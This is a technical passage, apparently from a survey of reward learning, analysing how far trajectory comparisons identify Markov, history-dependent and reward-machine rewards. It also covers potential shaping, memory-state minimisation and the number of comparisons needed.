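The rewards in both columns total 1 for *ab* and *ba* and 0 for *aa* and *bb*. In the right-hand column, the agent receives 10 for starting with *a*, and its next reward is reduced by 10. The totals would be the same with any other number, positive or negative, in place of 10, and the rewards for starting with *b* could be shifted in the same way by a different number.

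Comparisons determine the four utilities up to one constant, so they fix three of the history-dependent reward's six dimensions. The other three are the values of Φ for *a*, *b* and the empty prefix. A stage-dependent Markov reward has four dimensions, and comparisons fix two of them, the differences r(1, a) − r(1, b) and r(2, a) − r(2, b). The other two are constants, one for each step. The extra dimension that comparisons fix in the history-dependent case is the interaction contrast, which the Markov form assumes is zero.

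In general, let *N* = *SA*, and suppose that every sequence of state-action pairs can occur.

| Kind of reward | Numbers | Fixed by comparisons | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage-dependent Markov | NH | (N − 1)H | H |
| History-dependent | N + N² + … + N^H | N^H − 1 | 1 + N + … + N^(H−1) |

With 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, unlimited comparisons leave 20 of the 800 dimensions of a stage-dependent reward undetermined. For a history-dependent reward, they leave about one dimension in 40 undetermined, or about 3 × 10^30 dimensions. In the history-dependent case, every reward before the last step can take any value, as long as the last reward makes up the difference.

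Under the Markov assumption, r(1, a) − r(1, b) equals u(aa) − u(ba), so the answers determine how much better *a* is than *b* at the first step. Without that assumption, the corresponding difference r(a) − r(b) can be anything. The credit a Markov model assigns to single steps therefore depends on the assumption as well as the labels. Restricting the reward to a finite memory state can also rule out some of the rewards that fit the answers, although the memory state itself may then be ambiguous.

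### The same question for Markov rewards

Skalse and colleagues worked out the equivalence classes for stationary Markov rewards. In their setting, episodes never end, each later step counts for less by a discount factor γ, and the reward may depend on the next state s′. The counterpart of the prefix function is potential shaping:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced this transformation in 1999 and proved that it never changes which policies are optimal. The terms cancel along a trajectory, as they do for prefixes, leaving only −Φ of the start state. But here Φ depends only on the state, so there are far fewer ways to move reward between steps. If Φ is the same at every possible start state, all returns change by the same amount.

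Skalse and colleagues proved the following results, ignoring transitions that can never occur, whose rewards are always free:

| Data | What stays free in a Markov reward |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of full trajectories | Shaping with equal Φ at all start states |
| Noisy comparisons of segments of any length | Nothing |
| Noiseless comparisons of full trajectories | At least the same shaping, and positive scaling |
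| Noiseless comparisons of segments of any length | At least positive scaling, at most any change that preserves zero and the order of the rewards |
| Noiseless comparisons of lotteries over full trajectories | The same shaping, and positive scaling |

The noisy results assume Bradley–Terry choices with a known noise level. For noiseless comparisons of full trajectories, Skalse and colleagues left open exactly which reward functions are indistinguishable. The two-step example shows that this class can be larger than the one guaranteed in the table. If *a* is better than *b* by x at the first step and by y at the second, with x > y > 0, the order from best to worst is always *aa*, *ab*, *ba*, *bb*. The comparisons therefore don't determine the ratio of x to y, even though neither shaping nor scaling can change it.

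### When the ambiguity matters

The prefix ambiguity is harmless if the agent maximises total reward over whole episodes in the same environment. Changing Φ shifts every policy's expected total by the same constant, so their ranking stays the same. A separate constant for each start state is also harmless if the agent doesn't choose where it starts. But these constants can change how outcomes from different starts compare. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proves that potential shaping can reverse the preference between two distributions of trajectories whenever their start states have different distributions.

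The agent also needs access to the relevant history, as with any history-dependent reward. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that if a potential depends on the full history and no summary of it is sufficient, no finite enlargement of the state makes the shaped problem Markov. Any claim that shaping preserves the best policy must then be stated in terms of histories.

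Even a small change in how the agent adds up rewards can stop them from cancelling out. Suppose the designer fits an undiscounted sum but trains the agent with a discount factor of 0.9. Under the reward that gives *aa* 10 at the first step and −10 at the second, *aa* is worth 10 − 9 = 1 and *ba* is worth 0.9. The agent ranks *aa* above *ba*, although the labeler prefers *ba*. Fitting the reward with the same discount would prevent this.

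The ambiguity also matters for other episode lengths. If the episode ends after one step, the reward given at the end is the same for *a* and *b*, while the one with an advance is higher for *a* by 10. An advance for *b* would make *b* higher instead. Comparisons of two-step trajectories cannot determine which of these rewards is right. A Markov reward avoids most of this problem, but the free constant still matters if the agent can end an episode early. Adding 1 to every step makes no difference when all episodes last twenty steps, but it rewards an agent for prolonging an episode it could have finished in five.

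If only the transition probabilities change and episodes stay the same length, each trajectory keeps its utility but may occur more or less often. A utility learned from noisy comparisons therefore remains valid for every trajectory that the comparisons covered. But new dynamics can make new trajectories possible, and a history-dependent reward may have any value on those. Noiseless comparisons reveal only the order of the trajectories. That may be enough to find the best policy in a deterministic environment, but if the new environment is random, the agent may face a choice like the one between policies A and B, which the order doesn't settle.

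Demonstrations can be much more ambiguous when the dynamics change. Many models of demonstrations assume that the data depend on the reward only through the expected value of each action. Suppose an action leads to two next states with equal probability. Rewards of 1 and 1 have the same average as rewards of 101 and −99, so the data cannot distinguish them. If the probabilities change to 60% and 40%, the first pair still averages 1, but the second averages 21. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for such data, the learned reward can be essentially unconstrained wherever the transition probabilities have changed. Noisy comparisons of full trajectories avoid this problem because the labeler judges each outcome separately.

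### Segments and their missing past

For a Markov reward, comparing segments removes the ambiguity left by comparing full trajectories. Skalse and colleagues allow segments of any length, including single steps and empty segments. An empty segment has a return of zero, so comparing it with a single step reveals that step's reward. Real queries are more limited. If both segments always have the same length, for instance, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change any answer. Skalse and colleagues leave the effect of limits on length to future work.

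If the reward depends on history, the value of a segment depends on what happened before it, which the labeler may not have seen. For example, suppose a clip of someone turning a door handle is worth 1 if the person has the key and 0 otherwise, but the key is out of sight, so the clip looks the same either way. A Bradley–Terry labeler who knew the history would prefer this clip to one of waiting, worth 0, about 73% of the time if the person has the key and 50% if not. A labeler who didn't know the history might treat the clip as worth 0.5 and prefer it 62% of the time in both cases. A model with access to the complete history would then learn a reward of 0.5 whether or not the person has the key, and unlimited data would only make that estimate more precise.

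The preference for change disappears in the same way if each clip shows a single action. The labeler can express a preference between *a* and *b*, but not for switching between them. More generally, if a dependence spans more steps than a segment contains, comparing segments cannot reveal it unless the visible steps contain some trace of the past.

Segments that begin at the start of the episode, called prefixes, have no hidden past. In the two-step example, noisy comparisons of full trajectories determine three of the six dimensions. Comparing *a* with *b* as one-step prefixes determines a fourth, comparing a one-step prefix with a full trajectory determines a fifth, and comparing any prefix with an empty segment determines the sixth. The same method works for longer episodes, because the reward for a step is the difference between the values of two successive prefixes. Showing labelers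 the history before each segment would also help.

But this only works if people judge an unfinished trajectory by the reward so far. Someone who sees a person approaching the door with the key may rate the clip highly because the door is about to open. The rating then includes an estimate of future reward, which acts like a prefix function. Under the regret model, in which people judge how far the decisions fall short of optimal ones, a different set of rewards is identifiable.

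### Choosing a policy when several rewards fit

The usual approach is to pick one reward that fits and optimise it as if it were correct. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose considering the whole feasible set, which contains every reward consistent with the data. For each possible decision, they find the largest loss that any reward in the set would imply, and then choose the decision for which this is smallest:

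x* = argmin over x of max over feasible r of L(r, x).

For planning, *x* is a policy and L(r, x) is how far its expected return falls short of the best possible under *r*. The worst-case loss of x* measures how uninformative the data are for planning. If this loss is too high, one can either collect more data or accept a weaker guarantee.

Their approach gives a definite answer in the three-trajectory example. Let the best trajectory have utility 1 and the worst 0. Only the order is known, so the middle one's utility, *q*, can be anything between 0 and 1. Policy A is worth 0.5 + 0.5*q* and policy B is worth 0.8. Choosing A could lose up to 0.3 relative to B, if *q* is close to 0, and choosing B could lose up to 0.2 relative to A, if *q* is close to 1. Randomising, with A followed 40% of the time and B 60%, reduces the maximum loss to 0.12. The possible loss has no limit unless the scale of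 the utilities is fixed, which Lazzati and Metelli do by assuming that every step's reward is between 0 and 1.

They also developed an algorithm, Rob-ReL, that estimates how much better one policy is than another. It finds the smallest and largest differences in expected return that the feasible set allows and outputs the midpoint. Lazzati and Metelli tested it on a simulated three-lane road, where a person places different values on passing a ball, a square or a triangle. The data consisted of one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of trajectories. The feasible differences ranged from −0.62 to 1.02, so the data did not determine which policy was better. Rob-ReL's estimate was 0.2, with a possible error of up to 0.82, and the true difference was 0.39. Picking an arbitrary feasible reward could have given an error as large as 1.64.

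Lazzati and Metelli consider only stage-dependent Markov rewards. Allowing history dependence within the same bounds can only enlarge the feasible set, so it never reduces the worst-case loss of any decision. Suppose again that the labeler has compared *aa*, *ab* and *ba* but never *bb*. If the reward is Markov, *bb* must be the best of the four, so choosing it loses nothing, but if the reward can depend on history, *bb* may be no better than *aa*, and choosing it could lose at least 1, the difference between *ab* and *aa*.

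## When can a hidden memory state be recovered from comparisons?

A reward with a finite memory state has far fewer free parameters than an arbitrary history-dependent reward, but the memory state is hidden, so a learner has to infer it from the same trajectory comparisons. Noisy comparisons can determine how many memory states the reward needs and which histories must lead to different states, but not the step at which the reward occurs.

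Suppose all episodes have *H* steps and start in the same state. If the agent takes action *a* in state *s* at time step *t*, with memory *m*, and moves to state s′, it receives reward r(t, m, s, a, s′) and the memory changes to δ(t, m, s, a, s′). Both functions depend on *t* so that the memory doesn't have to count steps.

### Reward machines that no comparison can separate

Two reward machines predict the same answers to every query if they give every trajectory the same utility, up to a constant. Such machines can differ in three ways.

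Their memory states may have different names. In the key-and-door example, *m* could be 1 before the person picks up the key and 0 afterwards, as long as the rewards and the update rule change to match.

A machine may have redundant states. For example, it could use different states for people who picked up the key at the second step and people who picked it up at the third, even though the rewards from then on are the same. Merging the two states doesn't change any utility, and a designer could keep splitting states this way indefinitely.

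The machines may also pay the same reward at different moments. Let c(t, m, s) be any function that is zero once the episode is over, let m′ be the next memory state, and let

r′(t, m, s, a, s′) = r(t, m, s, a, s′) + c(t + 1, m′, s′) − c(t, m, s).

The added terms cancel over a trajectory up to a shared constant, as with the prefix function Φ for unrestricted rewards, but *c* can depend only on the step, the memory and the state. For example, the machine could give a reward of 1 when the person picks up the key before the last step. At the last step, it would subtract that 1 unless the person turned the handle, and turning the handle would now give a reward of 0.

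### A test for sharing a memory state

Let *h* and h′ be two histories of the same length, and let *w* be a continuation, so that *hw* is a full trajectory. The two histories can share a memory state if they end in the same environment state and

u(hw) − u(h′w) is the same for every continuation w.

Two histories that end in the same environment state can be followed by the same continuations *w*. If the difference in their total reward is the same for every *w*, the machine doesn't need to remember which history occurred, because it can give the extra reward before the histories meet. If the difference varies with *w*, the histories must lead to separate memory states, because a machine that starts from the same memory state and environment state gives the same rewards for the same continuation.

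For the labeler who likes change, u(aa) − u(ba) is −1 and u(ab) − u(bb) is 1, so the histories *a* and *b* need different memory states. The gap between these differences, 2, is the interaction contrast, so the test is the same calculation as before, with whole histories and continuations in place of single actions.

In the building with the locked door, one person has spent two steps fetching the key and another has spent them waiting in the hall. If both then go to the door and turn the handle, their utilities differ by 1, but if both wait, their utilities are equal. The reward machine therefore has to record whether the person has the key. When only one step is left and the person is still in the hall, there is no time to reach the door, so the machine no longer needs to record this.

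One memory state is enough exactly when the utility is additive, with rewards that may depend on the next state. If the utility is additive, the rewards along *w* cancel, leaving only the difference between the rewards along *h* and *h′*. For the converse, suppose that any two histories of the same length that end in the same state pass the test. Choose one reference continuation for each state and time step, and let *f*(*h*) be the utility of *h* followed by the reference continuation. Define the reward for each step as the increase in *f*. If *h* and *h′* have the same length and end in the same state, adding the same step to both leaves the difference between their values of *f* unchanged, so *f* increases by the same amount. The reward therefore depends only on the time step, the state, the action and the next state. Over a full trajectory, the rewards add up to the utility minus a constant.

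The same construction works when some histories fail the test. Histories that can share a memory state form a class, and each class becomes one memory state. The number of memory states needed is the largest number of classes for any one environment state and time step.

### From accepting strings to adding up rewards

This test is a version of the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a standard result from the 1950s about finite automata that read a string of symbols and accept or reject it. Two strings can lead to the same state exactly when no continuation makes the automaton accept one and reject the other. If strings that can share a state are grouped together, the number of groups is the smallest possible number of states.

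Mohri, in *Transducers in Language and Speech*, proved the corresponding theorem for automata that add up weights as they read a string. Two strings again belong to the same class when their total weights differ by the same amount for every continuation. The smallest automaton that computes the weights has as many states as there are classes. Mohri's construction is the one above, with the lowest-weight continuation as the reference.

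Mohri also gives an algorithm for finding the smallest automaton. It starts with weight pushing, which moves costs as far as possible towards the beginning. If *d*(*q*) is the lowest cost of getting from state *q* to the end, pushing adds *d* of the next state to each transition's cost and subtracts *d* of the current state. This is the timing change described earlier, with *d* in place of *c*. After pushing, an ordinary minimization algorithm can treat each symbol and its cost as a single symbol and merge the redundant states. An automaton for episodes of fixed length has no loops, so the running time is proportional to its size. In one speech recognition example, the graph of possible transcriptions shrank from 38 states to 25 without changing the cost of any sentence.

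In a later handbook chapter, Mohri states that the smallest automaton is not unique, but that all the smallest ones have the same graph and differ only in how they distribute the weights along each path.

The result also holds for comparisons. Noisy answers can determine every utility up to one constant only if the link function is known and the queries are connected. When they do, they also determine every difference in the test, and therefore the smallest memory, up to renaming. They don't determine the timing, because all the smallest machines give the same utilities.

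The test can also work with less information. The difference u(hw) − u(h′w) stays the same when another continuation *v* replaces *w* exactly when

u(hw) − u(hv) = u(h′w) − u(h′v).

Each side involves two continuations of the same history, so labelers never have to compare trajectories with different beginnings. This helps when episodes start in different states and no query connects them. The noise level can also be unknown, because it only rescales the utilities, and constant differences remain constant after rescaling. With finite data, the estimated differences are never exactly constant, so choosing the number of states becomes a statistical problem.

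The queries must include continuations that distinguish the memory states, and trajectories that only reach every state aren't enough. Murjani and Patel (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, give an example in which an agent first sees a cue, left or right. If it then waits, it sees left or right at random, and if it runs to the end of the corridor, it sees the cue again. They compare a model that remembers the cue with one that has no memory and predicts that running shows left or right at random. An agent that always waits reaches each of the first model's two cue states half the time, but any given record has the same probability under both models, so no amount of such data can distinguish them. These data are observations rather than comparisons, but the same problem would arise if labelers saw people pick up the key but never saw anyone try the door.

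### A stricter test from economics

Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, studies how much of the past one must remember to evaluate consumption plans when preferences may depend on the whole history. Haskell merges two histories if they end in the same physical state, give every shared plan the same utility, and remain equivalent after any shared next step. This gives the smallest memory that allows step-by-step evaluation of plans, meaning that any other such memory makes at least the same distinctions.

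Haskell's test treats two histories as equivalent only if their continuations have equal utilities, while the test for reward machines allows the utilities to differ by a constant. Suppose every continuation is worth 1 more after *a* than after *b*. Haskell's test distinguishes the two histories, but a reward machine can add the 1 to the immediate reward for *a* and then enter the same state after either action. The stricter test suits a setting where present consumption and future utility don't necessarily add, because it may not be possible to move a constant difference into the immediate reward.

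Haskell also observes that how to match memory values across physical states is a choice. The same is true of reward machines. Someone could swap the names of the two memory states whenever the person is in the hall and keep them the same in the office, provided the update rule translated between the two naming schemes. Haskell adds that if the available actions depend on something in the past that the preferences ignore, an agent acting on the memory has to remember that as well.

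### What the order of trajectories leaves open

If answers are noiseless, the smallest memory can depend on which utility one picks for the order of the trajectories. Let *v* be an additive utility and let u = exp(v). Both rank all trajectories in the same way, but

u(hw) − u(h′w) = ( exp v(h) − exp v(h′) ) · exp v(w),

where v(h) and v(w) are the rewards along the two parts. If the value of the continuation can vary, this difference is constant only when v(h) = v(h′). The additive utility needs one memory state, while its exponential needs a separate one for every possible total so far.

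If *v* is the number of times the agent chooses *a*, the exponential needs 20 memory states before the last of 20 steps, one for each count from 0 to 19. If *a* is instead worth 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second and so on, every history has a different total, and the exponential needs 2^19 (524,288) memory states.

The utilities *v* and exp(*v*) are easy to tell apart from noisy answers. Suppose *v* counts the *a*s in a two-step episode. A Bradley–Terry labeler with utility *v* prefers *aa* to *ab* with probability 73%, and *ab* to *bb* with the same probability. If the labeler's utility is exp(*v*), these probabilities are 99% and 85%, respectively.

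A learner can still use the order to prove that one memory state is too few, as with the labeler who likes change. The learner can also look for the smallest machine that produces a given order, but the labeler's own utility may need a larger machine.

The exponential of an additive utility needs so much memory only because the rewards must be summed. *Pushing for weighted tree automata* (2017) covers automata whose weights multiply, where equivalent states differ by a constant factor instead of a constant amount. Under that version of the test, the exponential needs only one state.

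### Why episode length matters

The labeler who likes change might follow either of two rules. One gives a reward of 1 for each change of action, and the other gives a reward of 1 if the trajectory contains an odd number of *b*s. Both rules assign utility 1 to *ab* and *ba* and utility 0 to *aa* and *bb*, so no comparison of two-step episodes can separate them, although they differ on some three-step episodes.

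| Trajectory | Changes of action | Odd number of *b*s |
|---|---|---|
| *aaa* | 0 | 0 |
| *aab* | 1 | 1 |
| *aba* | 2 | 1 |
| *abb* | 1 | 0 |
| *baa* | 1 | 1 |
| *bab* | 2 | 0 |
| *bba* | 1 | 0 |
| *bbb* | 0 | 1 |

A labeler who counts changes of action and one who prefers an odd number of *b*s both need two memory states after the second action, but they group the histories differently. Counting changes requires remembering the last action, so *aa* shares a state with *ba*. Preferring an odd number of *b*s requires remembering whether the number so far is odd, so *aa* shares a state with *bb*. Comparing *bbb* with *aaa* distinguishes the two labelers, because the first is indifferent while the second picks *bbb* about 73% of the time. A search over pairs of memory states can find such a query for other machines.

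Comparisons therefore identify the smallest memory that suffices for episodes of the length that the labelers saw. A fitted machine may also assign rewards in longer episodes, but those rewards depend on which of the machines that fit the comparisons equally well the fitting procedure happened to return.

### Results that use demonstrations

Recent identifiability theorems for reward machines mostly start from demonstrations. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) assumes that an expert can see the memory state and acts optimally under an objective that encourages some randomness. The learner sees neither the memory state nor the rewards, but knows how likely the expert is to take each action in each environment state after each sequence of labels, such as the rooms visited so far.

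If the expert acts differently in the same environment state after two label sequences, the sequences must lead to different memory states. The algorithm collects all such pairs and uses a logic solver to find the smallest machine that assigns the two sequences in each pair to different memory states. It then fits rewards that make the expert's behaviour optimal.

The method is guaranteed to find a machine that explains the expert's behaviour after label sequences of any length, provided the learner knows the policy for sequences of length up to

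|S| · u_max²,

where |S| is the number of environment states and u_max is a limit on the number of memory states. The reason is that any longer sequence must repeat some combination of the environment state and the memory states of the two machines under comparison. Cutting out the loop gives a shorter sequence that reaches the same combination.

In one test, an agent patrolled four rooms in a fixed order on a grid of 16 cells. With four memory states, the guarantee requires sequences of length 256, but length 6 was enough. The solver found six machines, which differed only in how they labeled the three memory states other than the initial one, and these were the six possible ways to label them. In a smaller grid with a hallway between the rooms, Shehab and colleagues used sequences of length 9 because the agent needed more steps to reach every memory state. They assumed that the expert's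 action probabilities were known exactly, and left the question of how many demonstrations are needed for future work.

Another experiment shows how redundant states appear in practice. A robot earned 1 at every step after stacking blocks in the right order, but if it passed through a forbidden arrangement, it got a small immediate reward and then nothing. With up to four memory states, more than 1,000 machines fitted the behaviour. With a limit of three, only one did, up to renaming of states. Three are enough because success and failure pass the shared-memory test. After either outcome, the robot's actions no longer affect its reward, so the two outcomes always differ by the same amount. A machine can add that difference to the immediate reward and use one state for both.

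If comparisons allow two histories to share a state, demonstrations cannot separate them, because a constant difference in utility never changes the best policy. Demonstrations can miss distinctions that comparisons reveal. If an action's random outcomes have different values after two histories but the same average value, the expert may behave identically after both, while a labeler who compares complete trajectories sees the difference.

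*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) removes the assumption that the learner sees labels such as room names. The learner has only the environment states and information about the policy. The paper describes which trajectories are sufficient to recover the reward machine. In an active version, the learner requests extensions of trajectories it already has.

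### Results that use comparisons

*Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (2023) describes REMAP, an algorithm that learns reward machines from comparisons. But REMAP also relies on equivalence queries, in which the learner proposes a complete machine and a teacher either accepts it or provides a counterexample. A teacher can answer such a query if they know the correct machine, but not if they can only pick the better of two trajectories.

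The framework of Kausik and colleagues also uses comparisons and includes reward machines as a special case. Its guarantees are about how well the learned policy performs, and they do not require recovering the memory states.

### When the memory changes at random

So far, the history has determined the memory state. If the memory also changes at random, the closest established theory is hidden Markov models, in which a hidden state changes at random and produces an observation at each step. Allman, Matias and Rhodes proved in 2009 that the joint distribution of enough consecutive observations determines the transition and observation probabilities for almost all parameter values, up to renaming the hidden states. With two hidden states and two possible observations, three consecutive observations are enough. The proof treats the past, present and future observations as three separate signals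 about the current hidden state.

A labeler gives one answer about two whole trajectories rather than a signal at every step, and asking again may involve a new sequence of hidden states.

For example, suppose a labeler is in a good or bad mood with equal probability. Each *a* is worth 2 in a good mood and 0 in a bad one, and *b* is always worth 0. The mood might last for the whole episode or be drawn again at each step. If the labeler judges trajectories by their expected utility, each *a* adds 1 in both cases, so the labeler gives the same answers. Separately observing the labeler's enjoyment at each step would reveal the difference, because a lasting mood affects both steps in the same way.

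The labeler might instead judge by the current mood, in which case the choice probabilities depend on how long moods last. A Bradley–Terry labeler picks *aa* over *bb* 74% of the time if the mood lasts and 81% if it doesn't. But these probabilities may not fit any utility function. If the mood lasts and applies to both options, the labeler picks *aa* over *ab* and *ab* over *bb* 69% of the time each. Each of these choices implies a utility difference of 0.80, so *aa* should be worth 1.60 more than *bb*, but the direct comparison implies only 1.05. No machine with a deterministic memory can reproduce all three probabilities.

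When transitions are random, merging equivalent states may also fail to produce a unique smallest machine. *Morphisms and minimisation of weighted automata* (2021) notes that, for general weighted automata, the result of merging depends on the starting automaton, not only on the function it computes. Knowing the expected utility of every trajectory would therefore not be enough to identify the memory by this method.

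This may not matter for choosing a policy. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) proves that machines with random rewards have the same optimal policy if their expected rewards are the same. Kausik and colleagues likewise replace the hidden sequence of internal states with the probability of each current internal state given the observed history, and prove that this leaves every policy's expected reward unchanged. They also allow labelers to give feedback at several points during a pair of trajectories, which would supply more than one signal about the same hidden sequence. But to prove their learning guarantees, they assume that the observed history determines the internal state.

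## How many comparisons does it take to pin down each kind of reward?

Labelers can answer a limited number of queries. Drago and colleagues (2026) study how many a learner needs to recover a reward that is accurate for every state, action and step. This is harder than finding a good policy, which allows the learner to ignore states that good policies never visit. In *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020) proved that on the order of H²SA/ε² comparisons, times a logarithmic factor, are enough to come within ε of the best policy if a simulator is available. Recovering an accurate reward takes more comparisons, but the reward stays useful when the environment changes.

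A problem with 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps has 40 state-action pairs and 40^10 trajectories, about 10^16. A stage-dependent Markov reward has 400 numbers, one for each state-action pair at each step. Comparisons cannot determine one additive constant per step, which leaves 390 numbers to estimate.

Drago and colleagues call a reward compatible if it is in the same equivalence class as the labeler's own. If the learner asks only some of the possible queries, a larger set of rewards fits the answers. The queries are sufficient if this set is the same as the set of compatible rewards. Otherwise, the error is the Hausdorff distance between the two sets, which is the furthest that a reward in either set can be from the nearest reward in the other. The distance between two rewards is their largest difference on any single step.

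### Arbitrary utilities

A learner that assumes nothing about the utility must include every trajectory in at least one query. Each query covers two trajectories, so the example needs at least 5 × 10^15 queries. At four seconds per answer, about the pace of Christiano and colleagues' contractors, one labeler would need roughly 660 million years.

Noise further increases the number of comparisons needed. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) cites a result by Han and colleagues that on the order of *N* log³ *N* comparisons are enough to estimate Bradley–Terry scores for *N* unrelated items. With 10^16 items, log³ *N* is about 50,000.

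An environment has far fewer possible trajectories if the start is fixed and the transitions are deterministic, because the actions then determine the trajectory. With four actions and ten steps, there are 4^10 trajectories, about a million. Showing each one once would take 24 days of continuous labeling, and each extra step would quadruple that time.

Alternatively, trajectories can share parameters, so that an answer about one trajectory also gives information about others. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) lists sample bounds for scores that are linear in known features or come from a neural network. A Markov reward is an example of a linear score.

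### Markov rewards and noiseless labels

Suppose the labeler never makes mistakes and the reward is stage-dependent. Drago and colleagues prove that a learner that fixes all its queries in advance needs at least

HSA(SA − 1)/2

of them in the worst case. This is enough to compare every two state-action pairs at every step, or 7,800 queries in the example. Transitivity can't replace a query between two neighbours in the order, because no third pair lies between them, and the learner doesn't know in advance which pairs are neighbours.

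A learner that chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers can sort the pairs instead, and the lower bound falls to the order of HSA log₂(SA). Sorting 40 items takes at least 160 comparisons in the worst case, so ten steps take about 1,600.

These are only lower bounds, and sorting the pairs at each step doesn't always determine the order of the trajectories. With two actions and two steps, the first formula gives two queries, enough to learn which action is better at each step. But the ranking also depends on which step matters more, so additive utilities can rank the four trajectories in eight ways, too many for two answers to distinguish. A learner that adapts its queries needs three queries, and one that fixes them in advance needs four.

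Drago and colleagues conclude that leaving out a single necessary query can lead to an error of R_max, the maximum reward. Suppose two state-action pairs are neighbours in the order at some step, and the learner never compares them. Both orders then fit the data. One fitted reward could give the first pair R_max and the second almost nothing, while another does the reverse.

Under the paper's definition of distance, the error should be R_max/2. A reward that is close to R_max/2 everywhere can produce any compatible order through tiny differences, and it is never more than about R_max/2 from any other reward. This is also the largest error possible under that definition, so missing one query can leave as large an error as making no queries.

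Noiseless answers don't show how large a difference is even when the learner asks every query, so the result is less alarming than it looks. The missing query adds uncertainty about the order. If the two pairs are almost equally good, an agent that confuses their order loses little, unless the fitted reward exaggerates the difference.

### Noisy labels

With noisy labels, the choice probabilities do determine the sizes of the reward differences. If two trajectories are identical except for the state-action pair at one step, the log-odds of the choice give the difference between the two rewards at that step. If the labeler could report the probability itself, H(SA − 1) queries would be necessary and sufficient, which is 390 in the example.

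In practice, the learner has to estimate each probability from repeated answers. After *n* answers to a query with choice probability *p*, the observed frequency has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). The slope of the log-odds is 1/(p(1 − p)), so the estimated utility gap has a standard error of about

1/√( n p(1 − p) ).

Each label therefore contributes p(1 − p) units of information about the gap. Statisticians call this quantity the Fisher information.

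| Utility gap | Choice probability | Information per label | Labels for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 400 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 510 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 2,200 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 15,000 |

At a gap of 5, a label carries about 1/38 as much information as a label from an even choice. The labeler picks the worse trajectory about once in 150 queries, and we can tell a gap of 5 from a gap of 10 only by how often those mistakes occur. If the labeler also answers at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, the fraction drops to about 1/300, because random mistakes greatly outnumber the informative ones.

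Drago and colleagues reach the same conclusion from their upper bound. Let *V* be the smallest value of p(1 − p) among the queries. Their method recovers the reward with probability at least 1 − α after a number of comparisons of the order

S⁴A⁴H ln(1/α) / (ε²V²),

apart from further logarithmic factors and provided that R_max is not much larger than *SA*. Here ε² is the allowed sum of squared errors over the *SA* rewards at one step. The bound is smallest when V = 1/4, which means that every choice is even. Drago and colleagues find this counterintuitive, since one might expect clear preferences to teach the learner more, and they suggest that it may be a drawback of the Bradley–Terry model for this task. Clear preferences do teach the learner more about the order. A gap of 1 shows within a few dozen labels which trajectory is better, while a gap of 0.1 takes over a thousand.

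The number of comparisons needed depends less strongly on *V* than in the bound. The bound scales as 1/V² because its proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the error of an average without taking its variance into account. Using the standard error above, the number scales as 1/V. A gap of 5 then requires 38 times as many comparisons as an even choice, rather than 1,400 times as many.

### Chains of queries

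The method compares state-action pairs in a chain, the first with the second, the second with the third, and so on. The best chain orders the pairs by reward, because this makes the gaps between neighbours smallest. The learner doesn't know that order, so Drago and colleagues add a search phase. The search starts with all 780 possible queries at a step, asks the labeler each remaining query once per round, and drops those that are very unlikely to belong to a near-optimal chain. With a suitable setting, the total number of comparisons is of the same order as if the learner had known the best chain from the start.

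Tests of the method used small random environments with five steps. With three states and three actions, raising the maximum reward from 1 to 5 lowered the best attainable *V* from about 0.245 to between 0.14 and 0.19. At the strictest setting, the average search grew from 4,300 to about 191,000 rounds, although the five runs varied widely. A looser setting needed only 4,560 rounds at the higher reward, and *V* hardly changed.

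A label is most informative when either trajectory is about equally likely to be preferred, but measuring a large gap through a chain of such comparisons can take more labels than comparing its ends directly, because the errors add up along the chain. Suppose the learner wants to measure a reward gap of 5 with a standard error of 0.1. Comparing the two trajectories directly takes about 15,000 labels. Comparing each with a third trajectory halfway between them takes 5,700 in total. A chain of twenty nearly even comparisons, each across a gap of 0.25, takes about 160,000.

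The running example has the same problem. Suppose that ε = 1, which allows an error of about 0.16 per reward, and that the rewards are so close together that every choice is nearly even. The explicit formula in the proof then gives about 15 billion comparisons at 95% confidence. A large-sample calculation for the same chain gives about 1.2 million for an expected squared error of 1 at each step. Spreading the labels evenly over all 780 pairs at each step would reduce this to about 61,000, or 68 hours of labeling. The errors in the simulations were much smaller than ε, which also suggests that the formula gives far more comparisons than needed.

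All these counts assume that the learner can show the labeler any trajectory. To compare two state-action pairs at the seventh step, it needs two trajectories that match at every other step, which the environment may never produce. Drago and colleagues leave the difficulty of generating suitable trajectories to future work.

### A small memory

With *k* memory states, a reward has *kSA* values, and its update rule is a table with *kSA* entries, each of which names one of *k* states. There are therefore at most

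k^(kSA)

tables. Specifying one takes kSA log₂ k bits. With three memory states, the example has 120 rewards and 3^120 tables, so the structure takes about 190 bits. That is about as much information as 24 of the rewards, if each is stored to 8 bits.

A standard bound turns these bits into a number of labels. Suppose the learner has a finite list *F* of candidate models, one of which is correct, and picks the one with the highest likelihood. Consider a wrong candidate whose predicted choice probabilities have a root-mean-square error of *e* on the queries that the learner asks. The probability that this candidate fits *n* labels at least as well as the correct model is at most exp(−ne²/2). Adding up this probability over all wrong candidates with an error of at least *e* gives at most |F| exp(−ne²/2). So with probability at least 1 − α, the chosen model satisfies

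e² ≤ 2 ln(|F|/α) / n.

*FLAMBE* (2020), a paper on learning models of an environment, proves a version of this bound in which each query may depend on earlier answers.

The number of labels grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. For an error of 0.05, each extra bit requires about 550 more labels, so the 190 bits of structure require about 105,000. In the following table, each reward or utility takes one of 256 values (8 bits), the error is 0.05 and the confidence is 95%.

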